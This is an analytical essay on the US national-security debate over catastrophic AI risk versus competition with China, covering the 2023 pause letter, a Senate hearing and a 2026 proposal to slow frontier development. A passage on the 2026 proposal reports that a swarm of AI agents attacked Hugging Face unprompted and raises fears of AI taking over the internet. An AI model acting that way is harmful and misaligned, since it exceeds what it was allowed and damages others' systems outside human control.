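# Catastrophic AI Risk and Competition with China: The National-Security Debate of 2023

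## The two concerns and the people who held them in early 2023

In 2023 American defense and foreign-policy analysts had to reconcile two worries about artificial intelligence. One was that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, which was a reason to develop it slowly and under supervision. The other was that the United States might lose its technological lead to China, which was a reason to hurry. The debate took place in think-tank reports, congressional hearings and journals such as *Foreign Affairs*. Many of the participants had worked in the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies or the White House, and several held both worries.

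A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. In the spring of 2023 that meant GPT-4, which the San Francisco company OpenAI released in March. Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes mass harm through misuse (such as someone using it to build a biological or cyber weapon), accident, or loss of human control over the system. Strategic competition is the US government's term for its long-term economic, technological and military rivalry with China. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (2019), a body Congress set up to advise it, wrote that developments in AI "cannot be separated from the emerging strategic competition with China".

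Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models, and it comes from specialized chips. Models like ChatGPT need thousands of those chips for weeks at a time, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Great Power Competition, With Paul Scharre*, an early 2023 podcast from the Council on Foreign Relations. Export controls are US rules that require a license to sell certain chips, chipmaking tools or other technology abroad.

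### October 2022 to May 2023

Four events in under eight months brought the two worries together. On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on China covering the most advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had helped prepare for the controls that fall with a speech in Washington on advanced computing, as The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* recounts. So the administration was already treating compute as a strategic asset when OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30. By early March, *What the ChatGPT Moment Means for U.S.-China Tech Competition* (Scott and Iyengar, 2023) was quoting Scharre on the trouble Chinese companies would have offering such tools without offending the censors.

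The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated March 22, 2023, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", and it asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared, externally audited safety protocols strict enough to make a system safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also called for longer-term regulation, with new AI agencies, tracking of large pools of compute, watermarks on synthetic content, certification, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

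By May 5 the letter had 27,565 signatures. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Prize winner, signed it, as did Elon Musk and Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Nine days after publication, the institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it was not asking for a halt to all AI research or a ban on products already on the market.

On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. WashU's *The AI Battlefield* (2023) reports that more than 300 industry leaders and researchers signed it. They included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, all companies that built frontier models.

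Neither text mentions China. The closest either comes is the phrase "all key actors," which left national-security readers to ask what Chinese laboratories would do during the six-month pause.

### The institutions and their analysts

Six research organizations matter most for the arguments that followed.

- The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a Washington think tank on defense policy. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who had led the Pentagon working group on autonomous weapons policy, was its director of studies; Bill Drexel wrote there about AI and China.
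- RAND is a nonprofit research organization with a long history of work for the US military. Its president, Jason Matheny, had served in the Biden White House and had earlier run IARPA, the intelligence agencies' office for advanced research.
- The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which Matheny founded at Georgetown University in 2019, studies the security effects of new technology. Helen Toner, one of its directors, also sat on OpenAI's board.
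- The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) is a large Washington foreign-policy institute, where Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, worked on the chip controls.
- The Special Competitive Studies Project is a nonprofit that Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, set up in 2021 to continue the work of the National Security Commission on AI. Schmidt had chaired the commission and chairs the project.
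- The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace runs a program on technology and international affairs, and its fellow Matt Sheehan followed Chinese AI regulation. Pascal and Hwang (2019), whose essay Carnegie carries on its site, had recommended a mix of competition and cooperation with China over an arms race.

Matheny raised both concerns before Congress on February 28, 2023, three weeks before the pause letter. The testimony, *RAND President and CEO Presenting to House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence* (Matheny, 2023), listed intensifying competition with China among the country's main challenges, then dealt mostly with synthetic biology and AI. Matheny warned that new biological tools could let a state, a group or one person construct viruses capable of killing many millions, on purpose or by mistake, and that new AI tools could produce cyber weapons and disinformation on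 an unprecedented scale. Matheny proposed six remedies, all of them tasks for the intelligence agencies, such as collecting more on foreign laboratories, assessing the risk that those laboratories accidentally misuse their technology, and sharing the findings with allies. None of the remedies would have slowed an American developer, so the testimony was easy for either camp to accept, but it left open what to do if the two aims conflicted.

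Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) came out on the same day. It treats the contest with China as one over data, computing power, talent and institutions, meaning the organizations that turn the other three into useful applications. On the Council on Foreign Relations podcast, Scharre said the American advantage was largest in hardware and talent. Institutions could squander that advantage. Between the wars, Britain had the same aircraft technology as the United States and Japan, but bureaucratic quarrels inside its military left it behind in carrier aviation. Foreign Affairs published a shorter version of Scharre's case, *America Can Win the AI Race* (2023), in April. It opens with the Industrial Revolution, when the countries that industrialized early turned their factories into military power and, by 1914, occupied or controlled over 80 percent of the planet's land.

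In *Reimagining Democracy's Defense*, a review of Scharre's book, Siddarth (2023) grouped Scharre with the senators and chief executives who had answered the pause letter by urging the country to speed up. This is a fair account of the book's recommendations, but it omits much of what Scharre believed. When TIME asked about rapid progress in AI, Scharre answered, "I don't know why more people aren't worried", and spoke of industrial accidents, accidents with AI weapons, and systems that might prove too dangerous to build. Scharre admitted that this was a minority view in a national-security establishment that "tends to prioritize staying ahead of competitors".

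The worry had a practical basis in reliability, which means that a system does what its users intend under the conditions in which they use it. Scharre told the podcast about a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which engineers spent a week training a robot to detect people walking, using Marines as models. The engineers then asked the same Marines to try to cross 300 meters and touch the robot without being detected. All of them succeeded. Two somersaulted the whole way, one hid under a cardboard box, and one stripped a fir tree and walked up dressed in the branches.

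### The argument before ChatGPT

National-security writers had already discussed much of this. The fullest early statement is CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), by Richard Danzig, who was secretary of the Navy under President Clinton. Danzig accepted that the American military had good reasons to seek technological superiority but denied that superiority amounts to security. He argued that deterrence, the usual defense of superiority, discourages deliberate attacks but does nothing about accidents. New technologies also spread soon after their invention, often to countries whose safety standards are "less ambitious and less well funded than ours". Each American advance therefore adds to the number of complex, poorly understood systems in the world and the ways they can interact. By this reasoning, pursuing superiority is likely to raise the risk of losing control, and keeping a human "in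 the loop" would help little.

Danzig recommended planning for accidents as seriously as for attacks, designing systems that fail less harmfully, and, hardest of all, helping opponents control their own technology, since an escaped pathogen or a runaway AI system in one country could harm every other. Danzig did not conclude that the United States should stop. Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* (2018) records the historical comparison Danzig had in mind. In 1914 the German mobilization plans were so intricate that when the Kaiser asked whether he could fight Russia without involving France, his generals said no.

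The report also reprinted a checklist that Matheny, then at IARPA, used before starting a research program. Its questions included how long a major competitor would need to turn the technology into a weapon, whether the United States would regret having developed it if someone stole it, and how foreign intelligence might misread the program.

Danzig's reasoning shows the direction of an effect but not its size, and he conceded that nobody could reliably estimate the risks. A reader who thought defeat by China much worse than an accident could accept every step of his argument and still choose speed. Danzig himself later put more emphasis on speed. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he said, by then a member of RAND's board, that the Pentagon did not need a wake-up call about AI but did need to "get out of bed".

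Scharre, who hosted the launch of Danzig's report, described a different mechanism in *Killer Apps* (Foreign Affairs, 2019), arguing that the real danger for each country was the perception of a race, because it would push everyone to deploy unsafe systems. Suppose a government is building an AI system that can break into an adversary's networks undetected. If it suspects, rightly or wrongly, that the adversary is close to having the same thing, it has a reason to cut testing short. Analysts call this pattern a race to the bottom, in which each side cuts safety because it fears that the other will. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), a draft paper about such races between states, links the pattern to the knowledge that a competitor may gain the benefits of deploying first. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) denied that an AI arms race existed and repeated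 the warning about perceptions.

By April 2023, Scharre, who had earlier asked officials to tone down talk of a race, was publishing under a headline about winning one. The positions are compatible, since a country can fear losing a race and also worry about what that fear will lead it to do. His view of the danger had changed more. In 2019 he told readers that there was "no need to fear a robot uprising" and that the threat would come from humans. The remark to TIME about systems too dangerous to build goes well beyond that.

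Horowitz, Kahn and Samotin (2022) set the two worries side by side most plainly in *A Force for the Future*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT was released. They wrote that the United States "faces dueling risks from AI". Competitors could overtake it if it moved too slowly, but it might build systems that "breed deadly accidents" if it moved too fast. They thought moving too slowly was the larger risk, and their evidence was mostly about the Pentagon's habits. The average time from laboratory to battlefield had grown from about five years in the early 1960s to a decade or more. The Navy and Air Force had also abandoned promising uncrewed aircraft that threatened the F-35 fighter program, while China was fielding a comparable drone. To illustrate the risk of accidents, they cited the Patriot missile battery that shot down an American F-18 in 2003 after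 its automated system misidentified the plane as an enemy.

They argued that the military should invent and experiment quickly, where they saw little harm in haste, but slow down for thorough safety testing before putting a system into service. One of them, Michael Horowitz, soon had a chance to apply this. He ran the Pentagon's office for emerging capabilities policy and served as a deputy assistant secretary of defense between 2022 and 2024, according to Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026).

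The scheme suits frontier models less well than it suits a drone or a targeting algorithm, which can do little damage until someone fields it. The signatories of the pause letter objected to training more powerful models, which falls in the phase that the essay treats as safe to rush. Horowitz, Kahn and Samotin could set that problem aside because they believed that high-level machine intelligence was, even on optimistic forecasts, more than half a century away. That figure already looked doubtful by the spring of 2023, and few people in the field would defend it now. They ranked the two risks with military accidents in mind, so their ranking does not settle the question when the risks include loss of control over a general-purpose system.

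### The question

*Regulate or Compete?*, an issue of an AI policy newsletter, stated the choice in its title. A year after the pause letter, Scharre and Chilukuri (2024), in *What an American Approach to AI Regulation Should Look Like*, still described it as a dilemma that was especially hard for the United States, which had more to lose than other countries. If caution causes delay, and delay matters in the competition with China, which concern should give way, or can one policy serve both? Both conditions are open to dispute, and analysts gave six main answers.

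1. A pause would help China, because American laboratories would stop and Chinese ones would not.
2. The American lead was long enough to leave room for regulation.
3. China was the likelier site of an AI accident, so the greater danger lay in Chinese carelessness.
4. Safety is itself a competitive advantage, because armies and customers need systems they can rely on.
5. Export controls reduce catastrophic risk by limiting the compute available to a rival and so giving the leader more time.
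6. Washington should negotiate with Beijing, because neither government can contain the risks alone.

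## Would a pause hand the lead to China?

Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota, the top Republican on the Senate's AI caucus, objected to the pause on the day the letter came out. He told Fox News that unless the Chinese Communist Party showed evidence of pausing too, the United States would hold itself back for six months while China carried on, leaving it at a "six months to a year disadvantage". Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, agreed that adversaries would keep developing the technology. Early reactions crossed party lines. Michael Bennet, a Democrat, and JD Vance, then a Republican senator, both wanted caution. Vance was inclined to trust Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak because they knew the industry.

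Rounds returned to the subject on April 19, 2023, at a Senate Armed Services cybersecurity subcommittee hearing on how the Pentagon could use AI. The exchange on the pause fills only about four pages of the transcript, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), but it contains nearly the whole case against the letter. The witnesses were Matheny of RAND; Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells data software to the military; and Josh Lospinoso, chief executive of Shift5, which works on the cybersecurity of weapons systems. Rounds told them that AI would decide all future great-power competition and that a pause was "the greater risk". He then asked whether anyone could expect competitors to stop, and what would happen if the United States slowed down while Congress studied the matter, and none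 of the witnesses defended the pause.

### The case in five premises

1. *China would not stop.* Rounds had said as much in March, and Lospinoso told him that adversaries would continue development.
2. *Nobody could verify a joint halt.* Matheny thought it would be "close to impossible" to broker an international pause that anyone could check.
3. *Six months is long enough to matter.* Sankar called the pace "breakneck", with breakthroughs every two days that people in the field had not thought possible.
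4. *The United States would not use the time well.* Sankar asked what would be different in "five months and 29 days", apart from the advantage ceded to the adversary. Matheny also found it unclear how the country would use a pause.
5. *Whoever leads sets the norms.* Lospinoso warned that a country that stopped developing AI would give up its leadership on ethics. Sankar pointed out that Beijing already required generative models to display socialist characteristics, and he feared that such constraints could become the standard for the world.

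If China would not stop and nobody could verify a joint halt, the pause would in practice apply only to the United States. It would then delay American developers by six months, add little safety, and let a government that most Americans distrust set the rules for a powerful technology. The argument also depends on some Chinese developer being close enough behind to benefit from the delay, a premise that no one at the hearing stated.

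In *AI Race*, an essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Prasad and Welch offer a reason why even a short pause might be dangerous. In a definite race, such as a marathon, it does not matter who was ahead halfway, only who finishes first. They think the AI race is an indefinite one, with no finish line and no loss that can't be reversed, so each competitor's position matters at every moment. Their example of an indefinite race is the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War. In 1906 Britain unveiled HMS *Dreadnought*, which outclassed every other warship, yet by the essay's count Germany had four ships of that type in 1908 and Britain had two.

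That seems to weaken the case against a pause, because a country can recover from a reversible loss. Prasad and Welch respond with an idea from Nick Mulder of Cornell, "temporal claustrophobia", meaning the now-or-never pressure on leaders who expect their position to worsen. If China drew level with the United States and Xi Jinping did not expect it to last, he might move against Taiwan while he could. They also argue that the side that first develops AI capable of transforming its economy would grow faster, and that in the Second World War the Allies' larger economies eventually outweighed the Axis powers' early military superiority.

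Mulder's own examples fit this use of temporal claustrophobia badly. In 1937 some Chinese Nationalist leaders thought Japan would grow stronger every year and that they should fight it sooner rather than later. In 1941 Japanese leaders expected to become more dependent on the United States. In each case a government chose war because it thought time favored its rival, and Beijing could reach the same conclusion if it saw the United States rushing to develop AI. Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026) cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that Chinese leaders who believed American companies were nearing human-level AI might act against Taiwan before the advantage became durable. Temporal claustrophobia is therefore a reason to fear sudden shifts in relative position, whichever side causes them, and does not clearly count against a pause.

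Prasad and Welch argued that the United States should extend its lead unless existential safety concerns "become overwhelming". They did not say how to recognize that point, and many signers of the letter thought it was close. The disagreement over the pause was therefore partly about how likely a catastrophe was.

### What the pause would have stopped

At the hearing, Rounds spoke of taking "a break from developing our AI capabilities", but the letter asked only for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Laboratories could have gone on selling, studying and improving the models they already had. The pause also left out almost everything the Pentagon then meant by AI, such as drones, sensors and targeting software. Rounds had acknowledged some of this in March, when he told Fox News that the signatories had not ruled out improving existing systems.

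The distinction disappeared during the hearing. Right after the answers on the pause, Rounds asked whether dozens of countries had already put AI into their weapons. He cited the 2020 Nagorno-Karabakh war between Armenia and Azerbaijan, in which, he said, loitering munitions had chosen their own targets without human involvement. All three witnesses agreed. But that war was fought more than two years before OpenAI released GPT-4, and a halt to training larger language models would not have affected such weapons, American or foreign.

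The same witnesses said that other obstacles were holding the military back. Sankar said that nobody in the government could use a leading language model on a secret or top-secret network. Lospinoso said that most major weapons systems were "not AI ready" because the Pentagon struggled to get even simple data out of them. A military that cannot yet use GPT-4 loses little on the battlefield by waiting six months for its successor. Because the military adapts commercial models, a delay in the laboratories might still hurt it after some years. That harm would be slower and less certain than the leap ahead by competitors that Rounds described.

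### Whether China would have stopped, and who could have checked

Rounds was right that nothing suggested China would halt. The signatories had not asked for a purely American halt, but they could not make a Chinese laboratory comply. The government moratorium they wanted as a fallback would have applied to American companies first.

The letter, however, asked for a pause only on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. A Chinese laboratory whose best model was weaker than GPT-4 could have kept training throughout the six months without breaking the terms. It would have narrowed the gap, and refusing to join the pause would have mattered only once it could train something better than GPT-4. The danger that China would overtake the United States during the pause therefore depended on how far behind it was. Prasad and Welch mentioned recent reports that Chinese engineers had built a language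 model better than GPT-4, but they introduced the claim with "for what it's worth" and did not base any argument on it.

The effect of a pause also depends on how much Chinese progress relied on American progress. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a later reply to the race argument, describes a Chinese strategy that some observers call "fast follow". China tries to catch up in chip production, where it is very far behind, and expects to do best in applications. If American laboratories slow down, Chinese laboratories have fewer new results to learn from and may slow down too, though it is hard to estimate by how much. The critics in 2023 implicitly assumed that Chinese laboratories would not slow down at all.

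Matheny's doubt about verification was harder to answer. He told the senators that AI lacks the usual intelligence signatures that separate benign from malicious use. Satellites can count missile silos, but a training run takes place inside a data center that may look like any other. In the same testimony, Matheny recommended mandatory reporting of large training runs and research into controls built into the chips. The pause's defenders could cite these proposals, since governments would need tools of this kind to verify a pause, but the tools did not exist in 2023.

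LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, later made a bolder reply to the race argument. It argued that two powers have more reason to call a truce when they are nearly level in a contest for a powerful military technology, because cooperation would bring both to the technology at around the same time and preserve the balance of power. Together with the argument from distance, this seems to answer critics of a pause whether China is far behind or close. In the first case the United States has time to wait, and in the second both countries should stop. But a government that suspects the other side of cheating will not keep a truce for long, so the argument for a truce works only if someone can verify compliance, and Matheny's objection still stands.

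### What six months would have cost

Rounds did not explain how a six-month halt could cause a disadvantage of up to a year. It might do so because engineers could leave, investors could move their money, and a stopped project takes time to restart. Lospinoso may have had such effects in mind when he said that a pause would "enfeeble" an industry working hard to keep the country on top, but no one at the hearing estimated their size. Without them, a six-month halt would shorten the lead by at most six months, and whether that loss would be disastrous or tolerable depends on how long the lead was to begin with.

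In an interview with ChinaTalk, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the argument that China would "just jump ahead" if the United States slowed itself down "absolutely correct". He also suggested that if the United States were two years ahead, it could spend six months of that lead making its systems safe. The two statements are consistent because a country can pause without losing its lead if the pause fits within its safety margin, the time it can spend on caution before its rival catches up. Amodei said that the plan might be futile, and he thought the United States would need something like export controls to create the margin.

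Sankar's remark about breakthroughs every two days gives the critics of a pause only limited support. When progress is that fast, losing a month does more harm, but governments and testers also have less time to understand each model before the next one arrives, which was the signatories' complaint. The remark shows that timing mattered a great deal, but it doesn't settle whether a pause would do more good than harm.

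### What the time was for

Sankar's question about the five months and 29 days was a strong challenge to the letter. The signatories' answer was the shared safety protocols, but they had not shown that anyone knew what to put in them. Sankar also believed that people learn how AI fails by using it and by red teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find its faults. But a halt in training would not have prevented either. Testers could have spent the six months on GPT-4, and Sankar gave them a reason to when he said that current models seemed more than human in their "sweet spot" and became "moronic" just outside it.

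Senator Joe Manchin, the West Virginia Democrat who chaired the hearing, did not want to repeat the delay between the internet, which he dated to 1983, and Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. He asked the witnesses for legislative ideas within 30 to 60 days. All three favored some regulation, and Matheny went furthest, calling for licensing of powerful models. So the people who rejected the pause agreed that the country needed rules, and they expected to write them while development continued. Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, said that there was "not going to be a pause" and that the country could only choose whether to lead.

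Congress probably would not have used six months any better. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Anthropic's head of public policy was still calling for a national law requiring testing of frontier models in September 2026.

Matheny suggested a better use for a pause than the signatories had. When Schmitt asked what kept the witnesses up at night, Matheny named new cyber and biological weapons for which there were no reliable defenses. He said this would most likely happen if someone stole the models from the United States or built them with American technology. "The strongest argument for a pause", he said, was that American laboratories needed to "get their cybersecurity together". The Senate Armed Services Committee transcript records technical problems at this point. Manchin then asked about data, and no one followed up on Matheny's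 remark.

Matheny's concession offers a reason to pause even if the goal is to stay ahead of China. If Chinese spies can copy an American model, every American advance may also become a Chinese one, and the lead is shorter than it looks. Six months spent on locks and access controls might then preserve more of the lead than six months of further training would add. This also answers Sankar without requiring the laboratories to solve any deep problem in AI safety. But laboratories can improve their security without stopping training, and Matheny preferred to write cybersecurity requirements into Pentagon contracts. His remark supports a pause only if the laboratories would not do the security work while they were racing, or if the next models would be so much more valuable to steal that the work had to come first.

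Lospinoso thought that guarding models gave the United States only "a time advantage". He said that an algorithm can't be kept secret once academic papers and doctoral theses describe it, and that the durable American advantage would be the country's data. He may well have been right, but Matheny had defended the chip controls on the similar ground that they could at least delay China's access to computing power. By the standards of the hearing, then, a measure that only gained time still had some value.

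### Who sets the norms

The witnesses disagreed more than their tone suggested. Sankar and Lospinoso thought that a country earns influence over norms by building the most advanced systems. Matheny also wanted democracies to keep the lead, but he said that guardrails, meaning rules on the development and release of powerful models, were part of keeping it. He said allies were looking to Washington for guidance, and being "the beacon for safety" would help win them over. On that view, some caution adds to American influence, although Matheny did not think this justified a pause.

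Sankar's worry about socialist characteristics concerned which products the world adopts. The letter would have left American companies free to sell GPT-4 everywhere during the six months, so the pause posed little immediate threat to the adoption of American products. His example also fits poorly with Rounds's claim that China had less concern about the ethics of the technology. Beijing's purpose was political control, which was not the signatories' goal. But it was not simply racing ahead, because it was placing demands on its own developers that American companies did not face.

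Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the technology industry promoted the contest with China in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings, partly to resist regulation. It quotes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". Sankar and Lospinoso both worked for companies that wanted the Pentagon to buy more AI. That is a reason to ask for evidence of how large the loss would be, and they gave none. They could still be right, and Matheny, who had nothing to sell, also rejected the pause.

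Matheny's objections held up best. Nobody could have verified a joint halt in 2023, and there was no agreed plan for using the time. Those are good reasons to think the pause would not have been worthwhile, but they don't show that it would have handed the lead to China. That would also have required China to be close behind, and the hearing did not establish that it was.

### The proposal of September 2026

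The argument came back in July 2026, when 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make a slowdown possible, but did not ask for an immediate one.

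On September 12, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) went further and called for slower progress now. He gave two reasons. Since roughly that summer, AI had been advancing much faster because AI systems were helping to build their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being told to. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

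Amodei's plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic immediately committed to doing. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei stressed that pacing did not mean halting training. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the call the same day. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, noted that it took the four biggest laboratories nine hours to endorse a slower pace.

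Amodei's proposal takes the 2023 objection into account. Bauschard reports that in the essay, Amodei limits any slowdown in the democracies to the size of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If American companies slowed by more than that, China could pull ahead, and Amodei thought this would put it "in a position to militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. After the essay, Anthropic's policy chief called for blocking sales of the most advanced chips to China.

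President Trump answered the next day that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins". Superville and Tang (2026) report in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* that he also accepted the need for some regulation, without saying what kind, and blamed unnamed "negative forces" for the warnings. Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar (2026) report in *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* that the White House AI adviser David Sacks also defended light regulation that weekend. Leavy (2026) sided with the president in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

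This would have been a fair reply to a unilateral halt, but it does not answer Amodei's proposal, because a slowdown no larger than the lead does not, by definition, let China overtake. To defeat that proposal, a critic has to show that nobody can measure the lead well enough to know how large a slowdown is safe. Bauschard comes close to showing this, although he was not arguing for speed. He asks what the lead is in, how large it is and how long it will last. One country may have the best model while the other has more robots, factories and energy, and a company that is ahead in September may be behind in October. If so, there is no single lead from which to calculate a safe slowdown.

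Other critics distrusted the source of the proposal. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said Amodei was arguing for concentrating power in Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a race driven by commercial incentives was dangerous, but asked why the industry should police itself and observed that the company proposing to slow the race was winning it. The newsletter essay *America First* questioned the China clause from the opposite side to Trump, asking why the United States could not slow down by itself if it is the only country that can produce a frontier model.

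### What had changed since 2023

The premise that the time gained by a pause would be wasted had changed most. Amodei wrote that a pause "made little sense back then", because the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. He compared studying their alignment risks, the danger that an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend, to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that researchers could learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This convincingly explains why alignment research has more to work with now. It is less convincing as a judgment about 2023, when Anthropic was itself building models to compete with OpenAI's. It also leaves out Matheny's point about theft, since laboratories could have tightened their security then, whatever their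 models could do.

If AI speeds up AI research, a month's delay also gives up more progress in 2026 than it would have in 2023, and the side that keeps going may pull away. Amodei answered in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up relatively little strategic advantage. He compared a mutual speed limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers while leaving each country its deterrent. The comparison holds only if a country slightly behind in AI could still deter the country ahead of it, and people who fear a Chinese lead tend to doubt that.

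Verification had improved only inside the United States. Embedded evaluators can tell one American company whether another is keeping its commitments, but they cannot inspect a Chinese data center. The employees conceded in their statement that the world still lacked the tools to manage the pace of all frontier AI development. Amodei ranked a speed limit on recursive self-improvement as the hardest thing to agree on with Beijing, much harder than a ban on obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons.

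There was also no evidence that China would slow down. Washington and Beijing were at least talking, and Trump's meeting with Xi later in September produced a hotline for reporting AI incidents. But Chinese state media had accused Amodei of using a "cold war playbook". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited in The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026), thought the link between safety and export controls had made China reluctant to discuss either.

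The China premise also carried higher stakes than it had in 2023. Sankar and Lospinoso had worried mainly about who would write the norms, while Amodei worried about military domination. People who disagreed about slowing down now shared the premise. Rounds used it to reject any pause, and Amodei used it to set the upper limit of a slowdown.

Amodei still opposes a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, Amodei (2026) calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But the essay also announced some unilateral steps. Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help improve the next one, though Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the company is also delaying the main training run of its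 next model by at least six weeks. Six weeks is about a quarter of the time the letter asked for in 2023, and the delay applies to only one company.

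## How large the American lead was and whether it left room for safety

A pause could hand the lead to China only if some Chinese developer was close enough to take it. In June 2023, Helen Toner of CSET, Jenny Xiao of Columbia University and Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University argued in *Foreign Affairs* that none was. They wrote *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* in response to the broader fear that any AI regulation, not only a pause, would make the United States lose its lead. Sam Altman had told the Senate in May that one peril of regulation was slowing American industry until "China or somebody else makes faster progress".

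### The case that China was years behind

"The Illusion of China's AI Prowess," a 2023 article in Foreign Affairs, argued that Chinese large language models, the text-generating systems behind products like ChatGPT, were well behind American ones. Chinese developers relied on American research and chips, which would make it hard for them to take the lead. They also faced much tighter political and regulatory constraints than American companies did. Even if new American rules slowed American laboratories, the article argued, China was in no position to surge ahead.

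To estimate the gap, Toner, Xiao and Ding relied on Chinese researchers, who had told them that China's language models were "at least two or three years behind" the best American ones. They also cited Chinese models that had fallen short of their publicity. In the summer of 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-sponsored laboratory, announced WuDao 2.0, which had ten times as many parameters (the internal numbers that determine how a model processes information) as OpenAI's GPT-3. *Forbes* was impressed, but WuDao 2.0 was a collection of separate models, so its total parameter count overstated the size of any one of them. Baidu presented Ernie Bot as China's answer to ChatGPT but introduced it with prerecorded examples, and users who later got access found that it made mistakes in basic math and translation.

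Chinese regulation was already demanding. Rules in force since January 2023 required providers of generative AI to "dispel rumors" that their products spread, and an April draft would have required developers to verify that their models' output and training data were true. A Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that the country's models were not even allowed to count to 10, because eight and nine bring to mind 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square protests. Nobody knew how to block only the forbidden topics, so cautious companies had to block a lot of harmless output too.

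The three closed with a warning from the Cold War, when inflated estimates of Soviet forces led American officials to make policy around a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap", neither of which existed. The analogy is a good reason to check claims about a rival's strength, but it can't show that any particular claim is wrong. Similarly, the cases of WuDao and Ernie Bot show that two products were oversold, but not how far behind the best Chinese laboratory was.

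### The study of 26 models

Two of the three, Ding and Xiao, had done more systematic work that spring. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (2023) examined 26 large Chinese models released between 2020 and 2022, selected as the most significant by parameter count and training compute. Ding and Xiao recorded each model's developers, funding, data, hardware and test results, interviewed researchers at leading Chinese laboratories, and followed discussion on Chinese social media.

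The hardware figures are the best evidence that Chinese developers depended on the United States. Seventeen of the models used chips from Nvidia, the California company that dominates the market, and three used only Chinese chips. The developers of the other six did not specify. One of the 17, Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan, also ran partly on Huawei processors. Developers were short of compute too. Huawei's team stopped training its largest PanGu-α model early, after 40 billion tokens (the fragments of text from which a model learns). Alibaba planned to train a model called PLUG for 120 days but stopped after 35.

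However, the study suggests a smaller American lead than the essay does. In April, Ding and Xiao judged the top Chinese models "not far behind" the best Western ones. Within a year of GPT-3's announcement, Chinese developers had built larger models, and Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 had set a record on SuperGLUE, a standard English-language test. In June, the same two scholars wrote of a gap of two or three years.

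The sample ended in November 2022, so the study could not compare Chinese models with GPT-4, which was a large advance over earlier American models. Ding and Xiao also knew that parameter counts were a rough guide. Still, the more systematic evidence pointed to a smaller gap, and the longer estimate of "two or three years" came from conversations, so readers in 2023 should have treated it as informed opinion.

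### What regulation costs and what a leader can afford

The essay can support both the claim that regulation slows American developers only a little and the separate claim that the United States was far enough ahead to accept some slowdown.

The evidence that regulation wouldn't slow AI developers much is weak. Toner, Xiao and Ding wrote that carefully designed rules need not obstruct innovation, and that AI companies were asking for rules. But they also counted regulation among the burdens holding China back, so they accepted that some rules do slow developers down. How much a rule slows them depends on what it requires. Testing a finished model for dangerous abilities is more feasible than verifying the truth of everything in its training data, which is close to impossible.

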